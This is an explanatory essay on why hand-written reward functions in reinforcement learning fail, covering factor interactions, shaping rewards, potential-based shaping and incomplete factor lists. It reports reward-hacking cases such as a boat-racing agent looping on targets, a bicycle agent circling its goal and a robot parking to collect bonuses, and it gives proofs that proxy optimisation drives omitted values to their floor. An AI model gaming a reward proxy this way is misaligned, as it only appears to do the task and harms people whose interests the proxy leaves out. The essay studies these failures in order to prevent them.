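# Why hand-designed reward trade-offs fail when many factors interact

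## Reward functions and the argument against weighing factors by hand

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, which researchers call the agent, picks an action in its current situation, then receives a number and moves to a new situation. It repeats this, often millions of times, and training aims to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. The method suits problems such as walking on two legs or driving a car, where nobody can write down the right move in advance but somebody can recognise a good result.

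The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, and each number is a reward. Usually a person writes the rule, and if it is badly written, an agent that maximises its reward will become very good at doing the wrong thing. Yet teaching gives surprisingly little room to reward design. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) found that the field's standard textbook has four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no measure of performance already exists.

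Some vocabulary makes the rest easier. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A trajectory is one run of behaviour, the whole sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. For a run of t steps,

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ

where r₁ is the reward for the first step and rₜ the reward for the last. (Many algorithms also shrink later rewards a little, a refinement that the plain sum leaves out.) Training searches for the policy with the highest return on average, since chance usually has some part in how a run turns out.

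Engineers tend to write the reward itself in a standard way. They list the measurable quantities that seem to matter, such as speed, energy used or whether the machine has hit something. Each of these is a factor; papers also say feature, attribute or reward term. They multiply each factor by a number, its weight, and add up the results:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

This is a weighted sum, or linear reward, where the x's are the factors and the w's are the weights. The weights fix how much of one factor makes up for another. If a delivery adds 10 points and a collision subtracts 500, then 51 deliveries with one collision beat no deliveries at all, whatever else is happening. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that rescaling all the weights together changes nothing, so only their ratios matter, and a reward with n factors leaves the designer n − 1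 numbers to choose.

Most reward functions written as Python code take this form, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for writing and revising rewards. *Shape Your Body* (2026), a study of robot body design, trains its walking robots on 23 terms: two for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, two for staying "alive", and 19 penalties. The weight is 20 for joints that stray from their normal posture and 0.0001 for jolts that the motion sensor picks up. Differences in units explain part of that gap, but someone still had to choose both numbers. Even this reward isn't quite a pure sum, because it adds a floor at zero and a coefficient that scales everything except the two velocity terms during training.

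### A delivery robot

A hypothetical robot carries parcels around a large building at 1 metre a second. It uses 0.1% of a full charge per metre and regains 0.1% a second on its charger. It earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers. A full battery therefore lasts 1,000 metres, and filling an empty one takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, during which the robot delivers nothing. If the battery runs flat in a corridor, the robot stays there until someone fetches it.

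Now suppose the gauge reads 15%, enough for 150 metres. If the robot is beside the charger, it can take a parcel to a door 50 metres away, drive back and plug in with 5% to spare. But if it is 200 metres from the charger, it needs 20% to get back, so it will run out of power at least 50 metres short, whatever it does next. With 80% on the gauge, the distance hardly matters, since the robot can get back from 200 metres away with 60% left.

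So the importance of the battery level depends on the distance to the charger, and the importance of the distance depends on the battery level. This is an interaction, meaning that the level of one factor changes how much another matters. A weighted sum of the two can't represent this, because it gives a missing percentage point of charge the same penalty beside the charger as 200 metres away.

The robot also shows why the difference between reward and return matters. A designer who worries about flat batteries might add a bonus of 0.1 points for every second on the charger, even when the battery is full. The reward for one second of charging is only a hundredth of the reward for a parcel, but it adds up. A delivery to a door 100 metres away takes 200 seconds there and back and earns 10 points, while 200 seconds on the charger earn 20. The policy with the highest return therefore keeps the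 robot on its charger permanently.

### The argument in two parts

The case against weighing factors by hand has two parts:

1. The designer of a reward for a complex task cannot anticipate every factor that matters.
2. Even a complete list would not be enough, because the factors interact in ways too numerous and too intricate for anyone to specify by hand.

Either part of the argument can hold without the other. A designer might know every relevant factor and still combine them wrongly. A designer might also combine the known factors correctly but leave out another that matters, which in effect gives it a weight of zero.

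The same division appears in work on self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues write that anyone designing a measure of good driving must do two things: identify and quantify all the attributes that matter, and combine them into a single number. They list eight attributes: progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last alone includes effects on pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, the public body that maintains the road, pollution and the climate, so there are more than eight factors to weigh.

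Eight factors can be combined into 28 pairs and 56 triples. Most of these combinations probably don't involve interactions worth modelling, but the designer has to find out which ones do. The right trade-off also depends on whose interests count and where the car is. Knox and colleagues observe that values and driving culture differ between regions, and that the ideal might be many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input. A single function is tidier, but it makes context another factor that may interact with all the others.

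Some support for the first half of the argument comes from designers' descriptions of their own work. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, the roboticist Jerry Zhi-Yang He (2021) describes the usual process, in which the designer picks a reward, eventually finds an unusual environment where it encourages the wrong behaviour, revises it, and repeats the process when another such environment appears. His proposed robot treats the written reward as uncertain and searches for these environments during development, so that the designer sees them early. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. The result supports the argument because designers do miss things, but it also counts somewhat against it because a tool can reveal some of what they missed before it does harm.

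In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng argued in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for a task such as driving, it may be hard to write down exactly how to trade off the things one wants. They proposed inferring the reward from an expert's demonstrations instead. They still assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known factors, and doubted only whether people could find the weights. The argument from interactions goes further, because when factors interact, the right weights may not exist.

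Defenders of the weighted sum reply that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, because any curve or threshold can go inside the factors. Ng and Stuart Russell made this argument in 2000, and Shi and Knox, who keep the linear form, cite it. In the robot example, one factor with a large negative weight can replace battery and distance. It equals 1 when the charge won't cover the way home and 0 when it will. The reward is then a weighted sum that penalises the robot for having too little charge to get home.

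It does so only because someone had already worked out how battery and distance interact. The difficulty now lies in listing the interactions rather than combining the factors. With two factors and a known rate of consumption, that takes a minute's thought. With 28 pairs, some involving passengers' comfort or other people's safety, it may be most of the work of designing the reward. The reply is mathematically correct, but the practical complaint largely remains.

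### Impossible, too costly, or badly done

"Hand design fails" can mean at least three things: that no hand-written reward could be right, even in principle; that writing a right one would take an impractical amount of work; or that the people who write rewards get them wrong in practice. Writers on the subject easily shift from one claim to another, but the evidence for each differs in kind and in strength.

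Impossibility is a question for mathematics. It starts from what the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither affirms nor refutes it, and instead spells out what has to be true of someone's preferences between trajectories for it to hold. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that it can fail for the ordinary sort of reward, which depends on the present step and not on the history before it. (That is what "Markov" means here.)

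One of their cases has two situations with two possible actions in each, which makes four policies. Three are acceptable, but the fourth, which takes the second action in both situations, is not. If the designer wants the three acceptable policies to tie for best, the second action must be as good as the first in each situation. Taking it in both is then just as good, so any reward that makes the three tie for best also includes the forbidden policy in the tie. This is also an interaction, here between two choices, because each is acceptable only if the agent doesn't make the other.

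The designer can avoid the problem in this case by giving up the exact tie. If the second action earns slightly less reward in both situations, the forbidden policy comes last. For some other tasks, no such reward works. Abel and colleagues show that these tasks exist under each definition of a task they consider, including rankings of policies and rankings of trajectories. They also give efficient algorithms that build a suitable reward whenever one exists and report when none does. But the algorithms need the task as a set of acceptable policies or a ranking, and nobody has either for a car in traffic.

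None of this shows that hand design is impossible in general. The theorem covers reward functions of every form, whether written by a person or learned by a computer, so it gives no special reason to distrust hand-written ones. The robot is a counterexample to the strong claim, because a person can write its rule about reaching the charger in one line. The claim in the argument's second part that interactions "cannot" be specified by hand therefore has to mean that people can't do it in practice.

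The most important claim is therefore that tuning rewards by hand takes a lot of work, and the evidence for it is mainly testimony. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*, which describes work on a robotic car, says that good results typically require careful hand-engineering of the trade-offs between cost terms, and that demonstrating a few good paths is often much easier. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls the trial and error laborious even for experts. Eight research groups in autonomous driving told Knox and colleagues that they had each written a linear reward, then adjusted the weights or the factors until the agent behaved acceptably. Each adjustment requires more training to see its effect.

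These accounts agree with one another, but they don't give the number of hours or training runs that a good reward takes. Finding the weights need not take enormous effort, however. If a weighted sum is the right form and the factors are known, Shi and Knox can find the weights by asking someone to choose between pairs of imagined outcomes, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of factors. The claim that reward design is laborious is more convincing for interactions, because their method assumes the factors already capture every interaction.

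The most direct evidence that people do this badly comes from studies of the rewards they design. Knox and colleagues audited published driving rewards and found near-universal flaws. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled study of how experts design rewards. The experts tended to make the same mistake as in the charging bonus, judging each action by itself although the algorithm maximises the total reward.

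Bad results don't prove that people can't design good reward functions by hand, though. They may do it badly because the task is too hard, or because hardly anyone has taught them how. The second explanation is hard to dismiss when the standard textbook spends only four paragraphs on the subject. Knox and colleagues seem to lean toward it, since they offer eight sanity checks for a reward function and suggest a fix for each kind of failure.

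## Choosing what to score: final outcomes or helpful conditions

Anyone who writes a reward has to decide early whether to score only the result they want or also the conditions that tend to bring it about. The delivery robot's purpose is to deliver parcels. A charged battery has no value in itself, but the robot can't deliver anything without one, so a designer may want to give points for charge too.

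*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) quotes a passage from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook that advises designers not to use the reward to tell an agent how to do its job. An agent that earns points for subgoals might find a way to collect them without reaching the real goal. The designer should reward the outcome they want and let the agent discover how to achieve it.

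Designers often ignore the advice to score final outcomes. Published reward functions for driving commonly score helpful conditions, and so did many of the experts whom Booth and colleagues studied. Designers have a decent reason to do so, since a reward for the final outcome alone is usually sparse, meaning that it comes rarely and late. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that receives a reward only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place.

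An untrained agent acts roughly at random. Suppose the delivery robot picks one of four directions at each of ten junctions, and only one sequence of turns leads to the right door. It will get there about once in a million attempts. Until then every run earns zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for favoring one run over another. Even a success is hard to learn from, because the reward comes at the end and any of the earlier choices might have led to it. Extra points along the way, known as shaping rewards, give the algorithm a signal to learn from much sooner.

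### The parked robot

The earlier bonus for charging kept the robot on its charger permanently, which a designer would soon notice. Suppose a more careful designer instead rewards the robot for being charged. The robot earns 0.05 points for every second it stands ready for work with its battery gauge above 90%, and no bonus while it drives or charges. It now carries two parcels at a time, so each trip earns 20 points.

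A 100-metre round trip takes 100 seconds of driving and uses 10% of the battery, and recharging takes another 100 seconds. The robot earns 20 points in those 200 seconds, or 0.1 points a second. Standing still with a full battery earns 0.05 points a second, so the robot makes the trips and the designer sees nothing wrong.

A 400-metre round trip takes 800 seconds with recharging and still earns 20 points, or 0.025 a second. Standing still now earns points twice as fast as working, so the policy with the highest return is to stay parked forever. Working and standing still earn the same at a round trip of 200 metres. If the building has rooms on both sides of that distance, the robot will serve the near ones and leave the parcels for the far ones on the shelf.

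A smaller bonus would help. A round trip of d metres earns 10/d points a second, so the bonus has to stay below that rate for the longest trip the robot will make. For a trip of 1,000 metres, the longest a full battery allows, the limit is 0.01 points a second. The designer can work this out here because the building is simple and the robot's speed and power consumption never change. But a bonus that is harmless in one building can stop deliveries in the next, and tests in the first building won't reveal the problem.

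### Reward and value

The designer has confused reward with value, which are distinct in reinforcement learning. Reward is what the agent receives now, while value is the future return it can expect from its present situation if it acts well. A full battery has a high value because it makes deliveries possible, but the points for delivering parcels already account for all of that value. When the designer adds points for the battery, the robot can collect some of the credit for future deliveries without making them.

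Marklund and colleagues built an example with only three states to find out how much damage this can do. The reward is 0 in the "common state", −1 in the "instrumental goal", which represents a means to an end, and a large number M in the "terminal goal", which represents the end itself. The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step, so the agent usually spends a long time there. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

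The best policy is to always move. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a full circuit takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose a designer (or a program that learns rewards from people) gets the reward slightly wrong by mixing in some value. Marklund and colleagues define this error, which they call conflation, with an equation:

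c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

Here r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy and r̂ is the mistaken reward. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only rescale and shift r̂, so they don't change which policy is best. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. When β is 0.03, the mistaken reward is 97% true reward and 3% value. Because this agent never stops, V counts only the amount by which future rewards exceed the long-run average. The table below sets the value of the common state at zero.

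| State | True reward | Value | Mixture with 3% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 but is one step from a reward of 100, so its value is almost as high as the terminal goal's. Adding 3% of that value to its reward raises it from −1 to 1.9. Under this mistaken reward, a full circuit earns about 1 point per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.9. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward will stay there and get the lowest possible true reward. With these numbers, a β of just over 2% is enough to cause this.

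Their theorem extends this to any degree of conflation. For any minimum β, however small, every policy that maximises the mistaken reward earns −1 a step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. If β is at least 10%, for example, the proof shows that an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30 are sufficient.

The error is fixed first, and the environment is then chosen to make it disastrous, so the theorem doesn't imply that every small error is disastrous everywhere. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, a β of 1% does no harm, just as a small enough bonus leaves the delivery robot working. But the designer has no general rule for how small an error must be to be harmless.

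The theorem also applies only to this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in larger environments that have two properties:

1. Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but give a reward well below average.

The parked robot example has both properties. The robot can't deliver to distant rooms often, but it can stand fully charged indefinitely without delivering anything. When the rooms are near, it can deliver quickly, so the first property is absent and the same bonus does no damage.

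Marklund and colleagues also collect cases from real training runs. The designers of a boat-racing game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets without finishing the lap. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, but it circled the goal instead of reaching it. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward was learned from people, an agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

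These cases resemble the theorem but are not quite instances of it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a real reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and they leave a looser definition for later work. The cases do show that designers make this kind of mistake and that agents find it.

### Paying for progress

The bicycle led to a remedy. According to Bahrpeyma, it was this failure that prompted Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell to ask which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer, published in 1999, is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for more promising situations. When the agent goes from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

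F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the algorithm shrinks rewards at each step, usually a little below 1. Leaving γ aside for a moment, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. The agent gains points when its situation improves and loses them when it gets worse.

Suppose the delivery robot's potential is proportional to its battery charge, with 40 points for a full battery. Recharging from 50% to 100% earns 20 points, and draining the battery back to 50% loses them. Standing still with a full battery earns nothing, because the charge doesn't change, so the robot no longer has a reason to stay parked. (With γ at 0.999, standing still even loses 0.04 points a second.)

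The proof that this is safe needs only addition. Over a whole run, again without γ, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁)) = Φ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential at the end is zero, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the run started and on nothing the agent did. With γ included, the cancellation works in the same way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the general result: the expected return of any policy falls by the expected potential of the starting situation. Since every policy loses the same amount, their order stays the same, a consequence that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, and the best policy is still the best.

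If the bicycle's potential rises as it nears the goal, riding away subtracts the reward that riding closer added, so a full circle adds nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential-based form is necessary as well as sufficient to guarantee that the best policy stays the same, a result that *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates. Any other extra reward that depends on the situation, the action and the next situation will change the best policy in some environment.

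In the three-state example, adding a few per cent of a state's value to its reward can produce the worst possible policy. But using the same values as potentials does no harm, because the agent earns the potential only once, when it arrives, and loses it when it leaves the state.

The guarantee holds only if the task goes on for ever or finishes in an end state, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains. (The original result also assumed a fixed potential, but Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time.) Suppose the robot's day stops after eight hours, with whatever charge it has left. A last round trip of 600 metres earns 20 points for the parcels but loses 24 for the charge it uses. The robot has no time left to recover those points, so it would score higher by standing still. The designer can prevent this by setting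 the potential to zero at the end of every run, whatever the battery level.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. Bahrpeyma notes that theory explains much less about when shaping makes a task easier. A helpful potential has to be high where the robot's prospects are good, and those depend on battery and distance together, so a potential based on charge alone is wrong. Still, a poor potential only wastes training time and doesn't change what the robot is trying to do, as a poor bonus can.

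### Leaving the means to the learner

If a designer can get the interaction between battery and distance wrong in the potential without changing the best policy, perhaps nobody needs to write the interaction down at all. This is the best reply to the argument against hand-written rewards. Battery and distance are only means to delivering parcels. If the reward counts only parcels, a robot that runs flat 50 metres short of its charger earns nothing more until someone fetches it. Training will then give a low value to having 15% charge 200 metres from the charger, and a much higher value to having 15% beside it. The computer learns the interaction from experience, and the designer's reward has one factor and one weight.

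On this view, much of the complexity that a weighted sum can't handle doesn't belong in the reward. *Rewards*, a page of the Farama Foundation's documentation for the driving simulator highway-env, takes roughly this position. Most of the simulator's tasks reward speed and penalise collisions. The page explains that the developers don't want to specify every aspect of good driving, such as keeping a safe distance. They expect a car to learn that for itself, because the car in front might brake at any moment. In the parking task, however, the reward rises at every step as the car's position, speed and heading get closer to the target.

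Whether a learner can find these interactions has to be tested by experiment, and robot charging is a good test case. In *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions*, Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer (2025) simulated a hygiene paper maker's warehouse using 400,000 orders from 89 days. Forty mobile robots shared three charging stations. After each transport job, the agent decided whether the robot should charge and, in most versions, to what level. Its inputs included the robots' battery levels, the distance to the charging stations and the length of the queues. The aim was to keep service time short, meaning the time between an order's arrival and its completion.

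Bischoff and colleagues compared four rewards, which contained progressively more advice:

- **Service time only:** a penalty equal to the average service time.
- **Queue length only:** a penalty for every order waiting.
- **Lightly shaped:** both of those penalties, plus a bonus for having robots free when orders are waiting.
- **Fully shaped:** the queue penalty, plus points for charging at good moments and penalties for charging at bad ones. This agent could choose only between a full charge and none.

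They trained each agent on four weeks of orders and tested it on the remaining weeks. They also tested each agent with and without a simple hand-written rule that sends any charging robot above 50% battery back to work if orders are waiting to leave the warehouse and no robot is free.

| Method | Average service time (seconds) | With interruption (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly shaped | 589 | 582 |
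| Queue length only | 675 | 602 |
| Best hand-written charging rule | 702 | 628 |
| Fully shaped | 720 | 582 |
| Service time only | 4,898 | 5,027 |

Rewarding the agent directly for short service times gave by far the worst result, about seven times slower than the best fixed rule. This doesn't refute the reply, because service time was still the right goal, and any policy that achieved 589 seconds would have scored far better on it than the one the agent found. The agent failed to learn such a policy. Its reward rose early in training, began to fall after about 200,000 of the 4 million steps, and never recovered.

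The way the reward measured service time probably contributed to this. Bischoff and colleagues define the average as the sum of all service times divided by the number of completed orders. After 35,000 orders, one order that takes 1,000 seconds too long raises such an average by about 0.03 seconds. The agent received a reward after every decision, so the reward wasn't sparse, but it barely reflected the decision the agent had just made.

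Queue length responds much faster. It is also nearly the same goal, because over a long period the average number of orders waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average wait (Little's law). This reward has no term for batteries or charging, yet the agent trained on it beat the best fixed rule, with a service time of 675 seconds against 702. That result supports the reply, but the lightly shaped agent did better still. The agent whose reward contained the most advice did well only with the interruption rule it had trained with. Without that rule, its service time rose from 582 seconds to 720.

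The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the fully shaped agent also had fewer actions to choose from and a different training set-up. Bischoff and colleagues also don't report the spread across repeated training runs. More importantly for the robot example, every agent had to charge once its battery fell to 20%. This rule guards against running flat with a fixed threshold that ignores distance, so no agent had to learn when to turn back, though the rule is a sensible precaution in a warehouse of 150 by 80 metres.

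Electric delivery vans in a city face a harder version of the problem. Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz (2026), in *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets*, simulated vans on the road networks of 20 cities. About half of the vans couldn't finish a shift on the charge they started with. Each van had to decide when, where and how much to charge, while competing for chargers with the rest of the fleet and with other drivers. It received +1 for completing its route on time and −1 for failing, either by running out of time or by letting its battery fall below a safety floor of 10%. The only shaping reward was a small credit for the stops a van completed before it failed.

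The best agent completed 98.6% of shifts, although it had trained in only four of the cities. A planner given full information about the day in advance reached 99.5%, and a simple rule (go to the nearest station when the battery drops below 20%, and charge fully) reached 73%. The reward had no terms for partial charging or busy stations, but the agents learned to stop for short charges and drive past crowded stations. The average wait for a charger fell from about 45 minutes under the simple rule to about 2.

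This is the best evidence for the reply so far, but people still supplied a lot of knowledge in other ways. The most successful learning method, proximal policy optimisation, didn't work from scratch because its random early attempts charged the vans so often that they did worse than if they had never charged. Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz therefore first trained it to imitate the simple rule. A second method, which evolves a population of neural networks, didn't need this initial training and completed 96.8% of shifts.

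They also designed the agents' main inputs by hand. Instead of a bare battery level, each van received the time it could keep driving before it reached the safety floor, a figure that equals 1 when the charge will cover the rest of the route. Another input combined the speed of a charger, the shape of the charging curve and the likely queue into one expected gain. This is much the same work as replacing battery and distance with "enough charge to get home", but they did it in the inputs rather than the reward. Mistakes there are less dangerous, because a misleading input can make the agent worse at its job but can't change its goal.

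An earlier warehouse study, *Battery Management for Automated Warehouses via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fits the same pattern. Deng, An and colleagues gave their agent one point for every order fulfilled by a simulated fleet of 640 vehicles. It learned to charge more vehicles early in the day and keep more of them working at busy times, and it fulfilled more orders than three threshold rules. A standard learning algorithm performed erratically because many of the actions it tried had identical effects. Deng and colleagues changed the algorithm rather than add a penalty for these actions, because they thought a hand-crafted penalty did not belong in a reward that measured a real quantity.

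The advantage over good rules can be modest. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Battery Management of Autonomous Order Pickers*, Shaji, Sobhanan and Defryn (2026) report that learned charging decisions raised the share of orders completed by up to 6% over the strongest alternative. Still, these studies together give good reason to doubt that people must specify how battery, distance and queues interact. A learner can often discover these interactions if its decisions affect the reward and it makes early progress in training.

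A learner can't find out in this way how the outcomes themselves trade off. Suppose the delivery robot works in a hospital, carrying both office post and blood samples, and its motor wakes patients at night. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for the post, but may matter a great deal for a sample. Noise matters more at 3 a.m. than at noon, and perhaps less if the sample is urgent. So lateness, contents, noise and time of day interact too. However long the robot drives the corridors, it won't learn how many woken patients an urgent sample is worth, because the answer depends on what people care about, which the designer has to express in the reward.

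Most of the eight attributes of good driving that Knox and colleagues list are final outcomes: collisions, time, the passengers' experience, effects on people outside the car. Dropping the means shortens the list but leaves the items that people find hardest to weigh. Some quantities are also both means and outcomes. Charge is a means of delivering parcels, but electricity costs money and charging wears out batteries, which the owner has to replace. In the study of delivery vans, the all-knowing planner charged each van 1.93 times a shift, about twice as often as the best learned agent. Its score depended on finished routes, so battery wear did not lower it.

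## Listing the factors, and what happens to those left out

Even if a learner can work out when to charge, somebody has to tell it which outcomes matter. For the hospital robot these include late samples, woken patients and the electricity bill, and probably others the designer hasn't thought of. Official lists can be very short. Knox and colleagues examined measures that regulators and companies use for self-driving cars, such as miles per collision and miles per disengagement (when the automatic system switches off or the safety driver takes over). Each measure combines the distance travelled with a count of one kind of unwanted event, so it covers only two of the eight attributes of good driving that Knox and colleagues list.

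Some factors are missing because they are hard to measure or not worth the trouble, and others because nobody thought of them. Pollution and carsickness are probably in the first group, since regulators presumably know about both.

### Why lists are incomplete

Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would set out what each party owes the other in every possible circumstance, and nobody can write one in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions to contracts. One of their examples is a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't mention a hurricane that wipes out the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

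Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply several explanations for gaps in contracts to rewards. A writer may fail to think of a circumstance, or may decide that working out and drafting another clause would cost more than it is worth. Some clauses are useless because no court could check them, just as there are some rewards that engineers can't implement. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

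A designer who leaves out a known factor to save effort can add it later, buy a better sensor or at least watch for damage, but none of these options helps with a factor that nobody foresaw.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why people fail to foresee so much. Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck, because excluding one harmful outcome leaves the others possible.

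Yudkowsky argues that people never consider plans they would find abhorrent, so they don't think to forbid them. He cites some early biologists who believed that selection for small populations would make animals restrain their breeding, because they had thought only of solutions they would have chosen themselves. When experimenters tried it in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism instead.

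The Outcome Pump can do almost anything, but a delivery robot can't blow up a gas main, so its designer has far fewer disasters to rule out. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that his argument is about how complicated human values are, not whether a machine could understand them. A robot could correctly predict that patients hate being woken and still wake them if its reward leaves that out.

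John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had met a similar difficulty in logic, which he called the qualification problem. His *Circumscription* (1980) considers the conditions for crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However long the list becomes, anyone can think of another requirement. The boat might leak, or a sea monster might swallow it.

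McCarthy's answer was to reason by default. A program should assume that the boat will work unless its facts imply otherwise, and drop the assumption if given evidence of a leak. A reward function also has a default, which is that any factor left off the list doesn't matter, but a fixed reward function keeps this default whatever happens. And while leaks turn up by chance, training searches the agent's possible behaviour for anything that scores well, including behaviour for which the default is badly wrong.

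Other factors stay off the list because people know them too well to mention them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If its reward counts only boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person paid by the box would walk around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases either. Law and custom supply implied terms, and the worker knows that breaking things could cost money or a reputation. The designer has the same knowledge but never has to put it into words. (Inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as a clue to what the designer wants, is one attempt to make robots read rewards in this way.)

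A designer can also overlook a factor because it never changes during testing. If engineers test the hospital robot only by day, it wakes nobody and its motor noise seems unimportant. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a similar gap in robots that learn from demonstrations. If a factor stays constant or rarely comes up, people have no chance to show how the robot should handle it.

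Their robot looks for factors that vary widely between demonstrations. If someone always keeps a coffee cup upright but carries it past a laptop at all sorts of distances, the robot says it is unsure about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks people to choose between two movements that differ in the doubtful factor. In simulations with few questions, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. But both systems need an initial list of candidate factors, so they can't ask about one that nobody listed. Also, a factor that never happened to vary might look like one the person had carefully kept steady.

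### What training does to an omitted factor

If the reward leaves out noise, an agent will make any amount of it to earn even a little more reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this kind of omission does serious harm.

In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The attributes share limited resources, so once those are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. The robot keeps changing the world until it has maximized a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the person wants that mentions only some of the attributes.

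Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. To prove it, suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The robot could then increase its reward by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and because space and attention are limited, their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for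 diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gain used up | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. After the best point, each further gain in the proxy takes away more value elsewhere than it adds. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 1% while the total value falls by almost 12%. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. The true value here is a sum with every weight equal to 1, so the loss comes entirely from the two attributes missing from the proxy, not from any interaction in what people want.

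The loss is limited in this case because the floor is zero. Suppose instead that the hospital values deliveries (D) and quiet (Q) equally, measures both as changes from today's level, and can have any combination with

e^D + e^Q ≤ 2

The scores for deliveries (D) and quiet are both 0 today. If the reward counts only deliveries and quiet can't fall below −1, the robot lets quiet drop to −1 to raise D to 0.49, and the total falls to −0.51. With a floor of −10, D reaches 0.69 and the total falls to −9.31. D can never rise above about 0.69 however much quiet the robot gives up, so without a floor it could lose an unlimited amount of quiet for a small gain in deliveries.

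Their second theorem gives the general condition for such unlimited losses: for every level of total value, the achievable states at least that good must form a bounded set. If this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of total value, however low, optimisation will eventually take the total below that level, provided the minimum possible value of one missing attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be fully optimised without such a guaranteed loss. The condition tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or becomes harder to increase, which is common.

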